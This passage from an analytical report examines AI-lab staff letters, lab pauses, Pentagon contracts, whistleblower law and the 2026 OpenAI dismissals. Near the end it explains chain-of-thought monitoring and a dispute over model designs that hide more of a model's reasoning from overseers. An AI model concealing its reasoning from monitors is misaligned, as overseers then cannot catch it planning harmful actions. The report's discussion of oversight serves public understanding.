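Cimino's explanation is plausible for pacing in general, but it doesn't explain why the June power to block models had become a power to ask a judge to block them. Zvi also argued that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it would settle for, and that lawmakers will negotiate down from there. If so, the draft shows better than the July statement how much regulation Anthropic was willing to fight for, at least that month.

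### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November Amodei published a second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier", with five principles for legislation. It went well beyond the draft. He now wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took him to be opposing broad preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Amodei's essay also listed steps Anthropic had taken on its own, so readers can compare what the company asked of everyone with what it was already doing.

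| Amodei's proposal for all frontier labs | Anthropic's own practice |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before release | Has begun to do this |
| Submit to mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties | No equivalent, since this needs a law |
| Accept evaluators with employee-like access | Already works with some |
| Wait 60–90 days before a powerful new model helps to develop its successors | A 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work |
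| Stop training or deployment when capabilities pass set limits and safeguards haven't kept up | Has put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks |

The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60 days that Amodei wanted as a legal minimum. InfoCom described it as something Anthropic planned to try, while Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported it as a rule already in force. The gap is consistent with the letter's reasoning. A lab that waits alone falls behind its competitors, so it may sincerely want a longer wait for everybody than it will accept alone. The 14-day figure also shows roughly how long Anthropic was prepared to wait when no other lab had to.

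Anthropic's postponement of a training run is the clearest case of a company that supported the letter later slowing part of its own work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment weren't good enough by January. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security and monitoring work, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

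Anthropic can still reverse this choice. Amodei wrote that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, and added that if the company ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". He gave no criteria for making that judgment. Calvin's complaint about the Responsible Scaling Policy applies here, because a chief executive's assurance had taken the place of a written commitment. Amodei answered Calvin with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Those decisions are good evidence of what Anthropic has been willing to do, but they don't oblige it to make the same choices again.

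### Pauses with other causes

Altman said the July break-in at Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reported. OpenAI told Nolan that it also deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. A company would have to take these steps after a serious breach whatever it thought of the letter, so they don't show that OpenAI was acting on its July statement.

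Anthropic suspended two models for a different reason. US export controls required it to, and it restored access on 1 July, before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared.

One way to separate these cases is by what would end the pause. After a breach, a company can resume once it has found and fixed the fault, and under a government order it can resume when the government agrees. A company that is pacing itself holds back although nothing has gone wrong, and waits until its safeguards are good enough for what the next model might do. Anthropic's training delay fits that description, because Amodei said no security incident had caused it. Its hold on new frontier releases is harder to classify. Anthropic said the hold would last until the company was better at flagging misuse, which would partly fix a known fault and partly prepare for stronger models.

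Even the training delay may not have resulted from the July endorsement. Anthropic had been worried about automated research since at least June and might have postponed the run even if no employee had signed anything. The same belief could have led to both the endorsement and the delay.

Other companies kept releasing models. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. Neither company broke a promise, because Google had never supported the letter and OpenAI had supported only the development of tools, which a company can do without slowing down. Meta delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, although it hadn't endorsed anything.

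## What happens when staff and their company disagree?

Most signers of *Pacing the Frontier* worked for companies that already supported what it asked for. In four other cases, staff asked for something their company's leaders opposed or were about to trade away. Staff won most of what they wanted in one case and lost in two, and people still disagree about who won the fourth.

### OpenAI's board, November 2023

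On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter to the board. They wanted every director to resign, two new independent directors to take over, and Altman to return along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary that the two men were going to run.

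More than 700 of about 770 employees (over 90%) eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member who had voted for the dismissal.

The board had given staff almost no explanation. According to the signers, it had also told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A threat to leave puts little pressure on directors who really believe that, because they would accept losing the staff.

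Altman and Brockman were back within five days, and three of the four remaining directors left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, so the staff didn't get everything they wanted.

The threat was unusually credible because Microsoft had promised a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one, so people could leave together without a gap in their careers. If they had left, the board would have had a company with hardly any staff, and Microsoft would have gained the people who knew how to build OpenAI's models. But investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so nobody can say how long the board would have held out against the staff alone. The protest was also unusual for a staff protest because most of the company's managers were on the same side as the signers.

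### SB 1047, September 2024

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Writing in a personal capacity, they argued that the most powerful models might soon help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that companies could feasibly test for these dangers.

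OpenAI had already opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic had asked for amendments in July, and after legislators adopted many of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. OpenAI employees who signed were therefore openly contradicting their company, while Anthropic employees who signed were going only a little further than theirs.

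Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that a small model in a sensitive setting could be just as dangerous as the large, expensive models the bill singled out, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. None of the three companies that had objected to the bill changed sides.

The staff may have made the opposition look less united, but they had little to bargain with. Newsom didn't employ them, so they couldn't hurt him by resigning. The only threat of departure he had reason to worry about came from a company arguing against its own employees, when Kwon's letter warned that talent would leave the state. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company's letter influences lawmakers more than a letter from staff does, at least while lawmakers are still writing the bill.

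### *We Will Not Be Divided*, February 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It said publicly that it would prefer to keep serving the department "with our two requested safeguards in place".

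Surveillance was the harder of the two issues to settle. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, drawing on newspaper reports, explains that the Pentagon wanted to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. US agencies can buy such data from brokers, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did so and didn't think it needed a warrant. Anthropic wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use its models on this data. A ban on illegal surveillance would not have prevented this, because the government considered it legal.

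While Google and OpenAI were both negotiating with the Pentagon, their employees signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, a letter meant to stop either company from giving in. They asked the leaders of both companies to "continue to refuse" permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

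The joint letter by Google and OpenAI employees gained signatures very quickly. The Decoder gave an early count of 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. The total passed 200 on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The next day there were 573 signers from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. The total reached nearly 900 by 10 March and eventually almost 1,000. The organisers checked each signer's employment.

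OpenAI's leaders appeared to agree with the signers. On 27 February, Altman told employees in a memo that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, Engadget reported. The same day, the government designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for companies that an adversary might use to sabotage US military systems. Hours later, Altman announced an agreement between OpenAI and the Pentagon.

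### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines: the company's models may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. To help enforce these limits, OpenAI planned to run the models only in the cloud, behind safety filters it controlled, and to have its own staff with security clearances work alongside the government.

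The contract is looser than the red lines. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting its policy. It also argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud-only contract rules out. That argument is reasonable for a drone that has to work without a connection, but a model in a data centre could still pick targets for a connected weapon.

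The wording on surveillance drew more criticism. The first version of the contract banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" existing legal authorities. Transformer pointed out that almost any constraint would satisfy the first phrase, and that the second tied the ban to the same laws the government used to justify buying data. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said the agreement did not permit bulk analysis of commercial data, but he couldn't name the clause that prohibited it. Katrina Mulligan, who ran the company's national security partnerships, conceded that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying the data. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the company's assurances contained "a lot of modifying words".

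Some current staff also dissented. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, resigned. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) quotes her as saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

On 2 March OpenAI announced additional terms that prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. This answers much of the earlier criticism, because Anthropic's talks had broken down over commercial data. The new terms still apply only to "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so an analyst who collected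 Americans' data while looking for something else might not violate them.

Outsiders can't easily check whether any of the limits hold. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI offered no proof, and most of the contract is unpublished. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman, quoted in Transformer, said it is unclear whether OpenAI's filters or the "all lawful purposes" clause would prevail if the filters block something lawful.

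OpenAI would say the signers got what they asked for, since it claims to have kept both red lines. Most of its critics would say it accepted the terms Anthropic had refused and described them more attractively. The fairest reading is that the signers failed to keep the companies together, which was the letter's main purpose, but OpenAI ended up with stricter terms than it first announced. Altman later apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". By then customers were boycotting ChatGPT, and the letter was only one of several pressures on him.

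### Staff briefs in Anthropic's lawsuit

On 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits challenging the supply-chain designation. Within hours, employees of Google and OpenAI filed an amicus brief, a document in which people outside a case give the court their views. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reports 37 signers, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. The signers warned that punishing Anthropic would make the whole American AI industry less competitive.

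The employees signed in a personal capacity, so their brief isn't a company position. Microsoft (2026) filed a brief as a corporation, supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order, which would suspend the government's decision while the court considered it.

The brief was also less rebellious than the open letter. OpenAI had already said publicly that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and said it had told the government the same. The OpenAI employees who backed a competitor in court therefore agreed with their own company on this point.

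Dean's part in the dispute shows that a sympathetic executive may have little influence. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to him separately in February, asking that Google adopt Anthropic's two red lines. He had already expressed support for Anthropic's position, and he later signed the brief. Seven weeks after the brief, Google agreed to terms that legal experts considered weaker than OpenAI's.

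### Google, April 2026

Google had faced a similar protest in 2018, when thousands of its employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The programme continued because Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work.

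Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from the principles in February 2025. In December the Pentagon launched a chatbot built on Google's Gemini models, and in March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for its unclassified systems, according to a timeline in The Next Web.

On 27 April 2026, Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work for the military. The February signers had objected to only two uses. The Google employees argued that their company can't see what happens on a classified network, so any limits it negotiated could be broken without its knowledge. According to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, they concluded that Google could be sure of staying out of lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and other harmful uses only by turning down all such work. OpenAI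 had claimed that its filters and cleared engineers would let it check whether its limits were being kept. The Google signers evidently didn't believe their own company could do the same.

More than 600 people signed at first, including more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). A DeepMind researcher later put the total at around 1,000 in an interview for Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Even that is only about half a percent of Alphabet's employees, though the share must be much higher at DeepMind, where many of the signers worked.

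Google had said very little to its staff about the negotiations. The researcher told Nolan that many colleagues didn't know about the deal, or even about the letter. Still, employees had been privately arguing against the deal. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he had "spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this".

Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on the day the letter came out. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) had appeared at about noon Washington time. Pichai therefore had about four or seven hours to respond to the coverage, depending on whether 4 p.m. was Washington or California time. Google had very likely made its decision by then.

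The first reports of the contract relied on one unnamed source. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* described it as permitting "any lawful government purpose" without exceptions for surveillance or weapons. Later coverage showed that the contract does mention both, but says only that the technology isn't meant for, and "should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. Experts told Nolan that this language does not bind the Pentagon.

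| | OpenAI's agreement | Google's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Domestic surveillance | Prohibited if deliberate, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" it |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate oversight |
| Safety filters | OpenAI says it has full control | Google must adjust them at the government's request |

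Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, pointed to the last row. He said that Google has to remove its filters if they stop the government from doing something lawful. He also warned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and that unpublished clauses could undermine the published terms.

Google defended the decision. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military, and told reporters that it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, as the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reported. A spokesperson repeated the company's position that AI should not be used for mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. The signers doubted that Google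 could enforce that position on a classified network, though they had never disputed that the company held it.

*‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a director resigned over the military contracts in June. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids, resigned in October. She had stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) excerpts a BBC report that found several other DeepMind employees who had recently resigned or were about to. The resignations do not appear to have changed the Pentagon contract.

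### What research can say about results

People remember dramatic disputes, so a few famous cases are a poor basis for estimating how often staff protests work. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025), presented at the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, takes a more systematic approach. Abdalla searched an archive of US newspapers for reports of Google and Microsoft workers acting for a political or social goal. The search returned 11,859 articles published up to 22 March 2025. Screening the titles left 1,201 to read in full, of which 154 were relevant. These described 153 actions.

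Abdalla classes petitions as passive internal protest, a category that accounted for 33 of the actions (22%). Anonymous leaks to the media accounted for another 33, and lawsuits for 25 (16%). The most common cause was pay, benefits and employment status, with 43 actions (28%). Pro-Palestinian and anti-war protests together accounted for 22 (14%), so disputes like those over Pentagon contracts are a small share of tech workers' protests.

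These figures cover the type, cause and date of each action, but not how often petitions succeed. Abdalla does argue that quick victories like Project Maven have become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more and now sign contracts that don't let them cancel under pressure from workers. Reported actions also fell after a peak in the late 2010s. Staff may be protesting less or, as Abdalla acknowledges, newspapers may have lost interest.

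In a second part of the study, Abdalla asked current and recent employees of the two companies who had taken part in protests to compare 37 kinds of action. They saw four at a time and picked those with the most and least impact, then did the same for risk. An action's score was the share of times people picked it as highest minus the share of times they picked it as lowest. Five people completed a full set of 74 comparisons.

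The raters generally thought riskier actions had more impact. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and it rose to 0.65 for immediate impact. Strikes and disruptions at work scored highest among protests for both risk and impact. Quitting was the second riskiest group of actions but ranked in the lower half for impact. However, the raters thought quitting in protest achieved much more than quitting quietly.

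The raters' answers were very consistent, but this only shows that these activists share a view of what works, and that view could be mistaken. Abdalla also advocates more radical tactics for tech workers, so it would be unwise to treat the ranking as a measurement of results.

### Does a threat to leave make the difference?

One plausible hypothesis is that a letter changes a decision when the signers credibly threaten to leave and address someone who can grant their request. The table covers the four disputes plus Project Maven.

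| Letter | Threat to leave | Could the addressee grant the request? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Several people resigned | Yes | Google didn't renew the contract |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Explicit, from over 90% of staff | Yes | Board met most of the demands within days |
| SB 1047, 2024 | None | Yes | Governor vetoed the bill |
| *We Will Not Be Divided*, 2026 | None | Yes | OpenAI signed with limits and then tightened them; Google signed in April |
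| Letter to Pichai, 2026 | None | Yes | Google signed the same day |

Only one of the four disputes clearly supports the hypothesis, and it is the least typical. Project Maven supports it less strongly, because only a few of the thousands of protesters resigned. The other letters carried no threat and didn't achieve their main aim, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But most petitions fail, so this is only weak evidence.

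The second half of the hypothesis is untested, because every addressee could have granted the request. The closest test is the separate letter to Dean. He agreed with the letter, but Google still signed. This single, unsurprising example suggests that persuading an executive isn't enough if someone else makes the decision.

The terms OpenAI added on 2 March are slight evidence that a company can change course without a mass threat by staff to leave. OpenAI changed a signed agreement within days, although few of its staff had signed the letter and only one senior employee is known to have resigned. Customer anger can evidently have some of the same effect as staff pressure.

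How much the company stood to lose by giving in explains the results about as well. Google gave up a single contract when it dropped Maven. By April 2026, it had seen Anthropic lose its government contracts and be labelled a national security risk for refusing similar terms. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted such terms, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had done so by early May, so a refusal would have left Google exposed without keeping AI out of classified systems. In November 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's board could have lost the company if it had held out, though most of the directors lost their seats when it gave in.

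Threats to leave have probably become harder to make as well. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network that staff once used to organise. A Google engineer who objected to military work in 2026 also had fewer places to go, since most of the company's main competitors had signed too. Anthropic was the obvious exception, but it couldn't have hired everyone and hadn't offered to, whereas Microsoft had offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff in 2023.

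The resignations at Google don't settle the question, because people left one at a time and after the company had signed. A better test would be a letter whose signers promised to resign together on a fixed date, well before the decision, and had jobs waiting elsewhere. If the company refused anyway, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. No AI staff letter since November 2023 appears to have come close to meeting those conditions.

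## What do signers risk, and does the risk make them more credible?

Signers who don't threaten to leave may still be risking their jobs, and people tend to trust a warning more when the person giving it has something to lose. How much more they should trust it depends on how much the signer risked, which varies a great deal between letters and between signers of the same letter.

### What a signature costs

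A costly signal is a statement that is more believable because someone who didn't mean it would be unlikely to make the sacrifice it requires. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in a 1973 model of the job market. In his model, a degree shows employers that a candidate is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, because studying is harder for less able people.

Applied to a letter, the idea is that a person signs if

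v + b > c

where v is what it is worth to her to say what she believes, b is anything else she gains by signing, such as goodwill at work, and c is the expected cost. Readers see only the signature. They can conclude that v is greater than c − b, and nothing more.

Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to say, "The world needs a way to slow AI down." Her job is worth $400,000 to her. She could say it in four ways (the amounts are invented):

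| How she says it | Cost (c) | Other gains (b) | Conviction it proves (c − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs anonymously | $200, for a tiny chance of exposure | None | $200 |
| Signs by name with her employer's approval | $500, for some abuse online | $1,000, for goodwill at work | None |
| Signs by name against her employer's wishes | $20,000, for a 5% chance of losing her job | $1,000, for public attention | $19,000 |
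| Says it as she resigns | $400,000, for the job | $50,000, for attention and new offers | $350,000 |

The employer's approval makes signing less risky and adds a reward, so in the second row even an engineer with no conviction would sign. She may believe every word, but readers can't tell from her signature. An Anthropic employee's signature on *Pacing the Frontier* is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than a Meta employee's, because Anthropic supported the letter and Meta hadn't. The risk depends on what people expected when they signed, so Anthropic staff who signed before they knew their bosses' position took more of a risk.

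The risk also depends on the signer. An engineer with offers from three rival labs risks less by annoying her employer than a colleague whose visa depends on the job. A co-founder has little reason to fear dismissal. A famous signer may therefore have risked less than an unknown one.

Even a very large personal risk proves only that a signer is sincere, not that they are right. It also deters moderately worried employees from signing, so a risky letter is stronger evidence of its signers' views but weaker evidence of their colleagues' views.

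Sometimes not signing is the riskier choice. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* found that four safety-minded employees appeared not to have signed the November 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return, which about 95% of staff signed. All four had left OpenAI by mid-May 2024, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the company had reportedly fired over an alleged leak. There is no evidence that OpenAI held the missing signatures against them. One of the four, Jan Leike, had called on the board to resign, so not signing didn't always mean siding with the board.

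### *A Right to Warn* and the exit agreements

Another of the four was Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. At the time, the company asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed it from mentioning that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or bound by contract.

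Kokotajlo refused to sign. According to Transformer, he said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI in future. He later described that equity as most of his family's wealth. His case is about as close to the bottom row of the table as a real case gets.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported on the agreements. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then told former staff it would not cancel their vested shares, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo's refusal is still just as convincing, because he couldn't have known in April that OpenAI would back down.

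In June he helped to organise *A Right to Warn*. Seven of its thirteen signers gave their names. Five of them, including Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI, and a sixth, Ramana Kumar, had left Google DeepMind. Only the seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at Google DeepMind. The six anonymous signers were four current and two former OpenAI employees. No current OpenAI employee signed by name, as the formula would predict, because they had the most to lose.

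The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff could raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.
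4. They would not retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

OpenAI had already met much of the first request before the letter appeared. Platformer noted that the company also had a hotline for anonymous concerns, but a company hotline doesn't necessarily reach a regulator or an independent body, which the second request required. The last two requests are harder to judge because they depend on how a company behaves when somebody tests them. The fourth is the most demanding, since it would sometimes let staff publish company secrets and keep their jobs.

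### What the law protects

Because *Pacing the Frontier* disclosed no wrongdoing, whistleblowing laws are little help to its signers, but some other laws might protect them.

| Law | What it protects | Does it cover signing a public letter? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Reports of catastrophic danger, or of breaches of the act, to the authorities or inside the company | No |
| California's general whistleblower law | Reports of suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or inside the company | No |
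| California's law on employees' political activity | Political activity, which courts have read to include supporting a cause | Probably, if the letter is political |
| EU whistleblower directive | Reports of breaches of listed EU laws, and in some cases making them public | Only if the letter reveals a breach |
| US National Labor Relations Act | Joint action by staff over their working conditions | Sometimes |
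| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Reports of AI dangers or violations to the authorities or inside the company | No |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the law most closely tied to frontier AI. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may not cover a recruiter. To be protected, employees must reasonably believe that their company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The law therefore protects a safety researcher who reports a dangerous model to the attorney general, but not one who posts the same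 report on a website.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who similarly wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a concern internally, but not those who go to the press or other private third parties. Bullock knew of no law that covered disclosures to an outside AI safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

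California's rules on political activity fit a petition better. Since the 1930s, state law has barred employers from using the threat of dismissal to control employees' political activities. Asking the US government to support an international effort on AI looks like political activity. But an employer would rarely cite a signature as its reason for firing someone, so a signer who sued would have to show that the stated reason was false.

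The EU directive goes further than US whistleblower law because it sometimes protects people who go public. They must usually have first reported the breach to the authorities without getting a proper response, or have good reason to think that the danger is imminent or that reporting would be useless. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act itself. But a letter that only warns that AI may become uncontrollable doesn't disclose a breach. Google DeepMind's main office is also in London, outside the EU.

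American labour law protects employees who act together to improve their pay or conditions, and this can include petitioning the government. It excludes supervisors, and so most of the executives whose names made the news. *A Right to Warn* had a good claim to protection, at least for current staff, because its signers objected to gag clauses and retaliation. *Pacing the Frontier* has a weaker claim. A lawyer could argue that automating AI research threatens the signers' own jobs, but the text is about losing control of AI, not employment.

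Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal AI bill in May 2025, and it doesn't appear to have become law. It would protect more people than SB 53, including contractors, and would stop companies from using contracts to waive those protections. It still wouldn't protect anyone for signing a petition.

### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the end of September 2026, and the news came out on 1 October. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what happened before the dismissals.

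The background was a dispute about monitoring AI models. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read it to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. Over the summer, staff at several companies discussed new designs for models that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni shared it in an OpenAI chat channel, and by August he and others at the company had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he removed company secrets before showing this version to Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt.

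On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their chats with an outside researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt of being the leaker, which Greenblatt denies. A week later OpenAI fired the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m.

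Each says that OpenAI gave a different reason.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared company secrets |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported her mistake within minutes |

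In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They added that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' letter described, and that OpenAI never fires people for raising concerns. The company told NPR, in a story carried by KJZZ, that the three had violated its policies more than once. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

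Wiblin thought the reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though OpenAI fired all three at the same hour. The differences aren't decisive, since a single leak inquiry could turn up three separate breaches. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to keep a personnel matter private, but its silence hurts its case more than the differences do. The researchers say they received nothing in writing, and outsiders can't check the company's account without a specific allegation.

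The researchers don't fully agree on OpenAI's motive either. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni was less certain, and part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

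### Did anyone pay for signing *Pacing the Frontier*?

No available evidence links the dismissals to *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI gave other reasons, and the researchers don't claim that signing was a reason, though their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies mentions the petition. The closest thing to a connection is Korbak's joke that "we should have paced ourselves", part of a list of sarcastic explanations that The Hans India quoted. OpenAI had also publicly backed the petition's aim, so punishing people for signing it two months later would be odd.

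The fact that all three had signed is weak evidence that OpenAI singled out signers, because all three worked on safety, where signing was much more common. By October, 394 people at OpenAI had signed, or about 3.8% of its staff by LinkedIn's count. If OpenAI had picked three employees at random from its whole staff, the chance that all three were signers would be about one in 19,000. Among safety staff, the chance would be one in eight if half had signed, and about even if four-fifths had.

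No company is known to have punished anyone for signing the July letter. Dismissals make the news, but a missed promotion or a dull new assignment usually doesn't, and the person affected might not be sure of the cause. Still, with more than a thousand signers and months of press attention, a policy of firing people for signing would be hard to hide. The risk seems to have been small for most signers, although they couldn't be certain of that in advance.

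Whatever OpenAI's real reasons were, the dismissals may have made staff more afraid to sign the next letter. If so, fewer of them will sign it, but each signature will be stronger evidence that the signer believes what it says.

Clearer rules could reduce some of that fear. Hindustan Times reports that when Anthropic gave METR "employee-like access" in the autumn, it told staff to share information with METR's people except in listed categories, such as the design of its models. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to spell out its rules for working with outside groups, so that nobody has to guess "where the shifting lines now are".

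### Coxon, Hubinger and the unnamed staff

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he left without any shares because none vest until an employee has stayed six months. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. If he had wanted only attention, he could have waited two more months and had the shares as well.

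He also gained fame, which can lead to work. His post had more than 115 million views within days. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his employer before Anthropic. The equity that Zvi says he pledged to donate is presumably those shares, since he had left Anthropic with nothing. A pledge is weaker evidence than a loss he has already taken because he could still change his mind, though breaking a public promise would be embarrassing.

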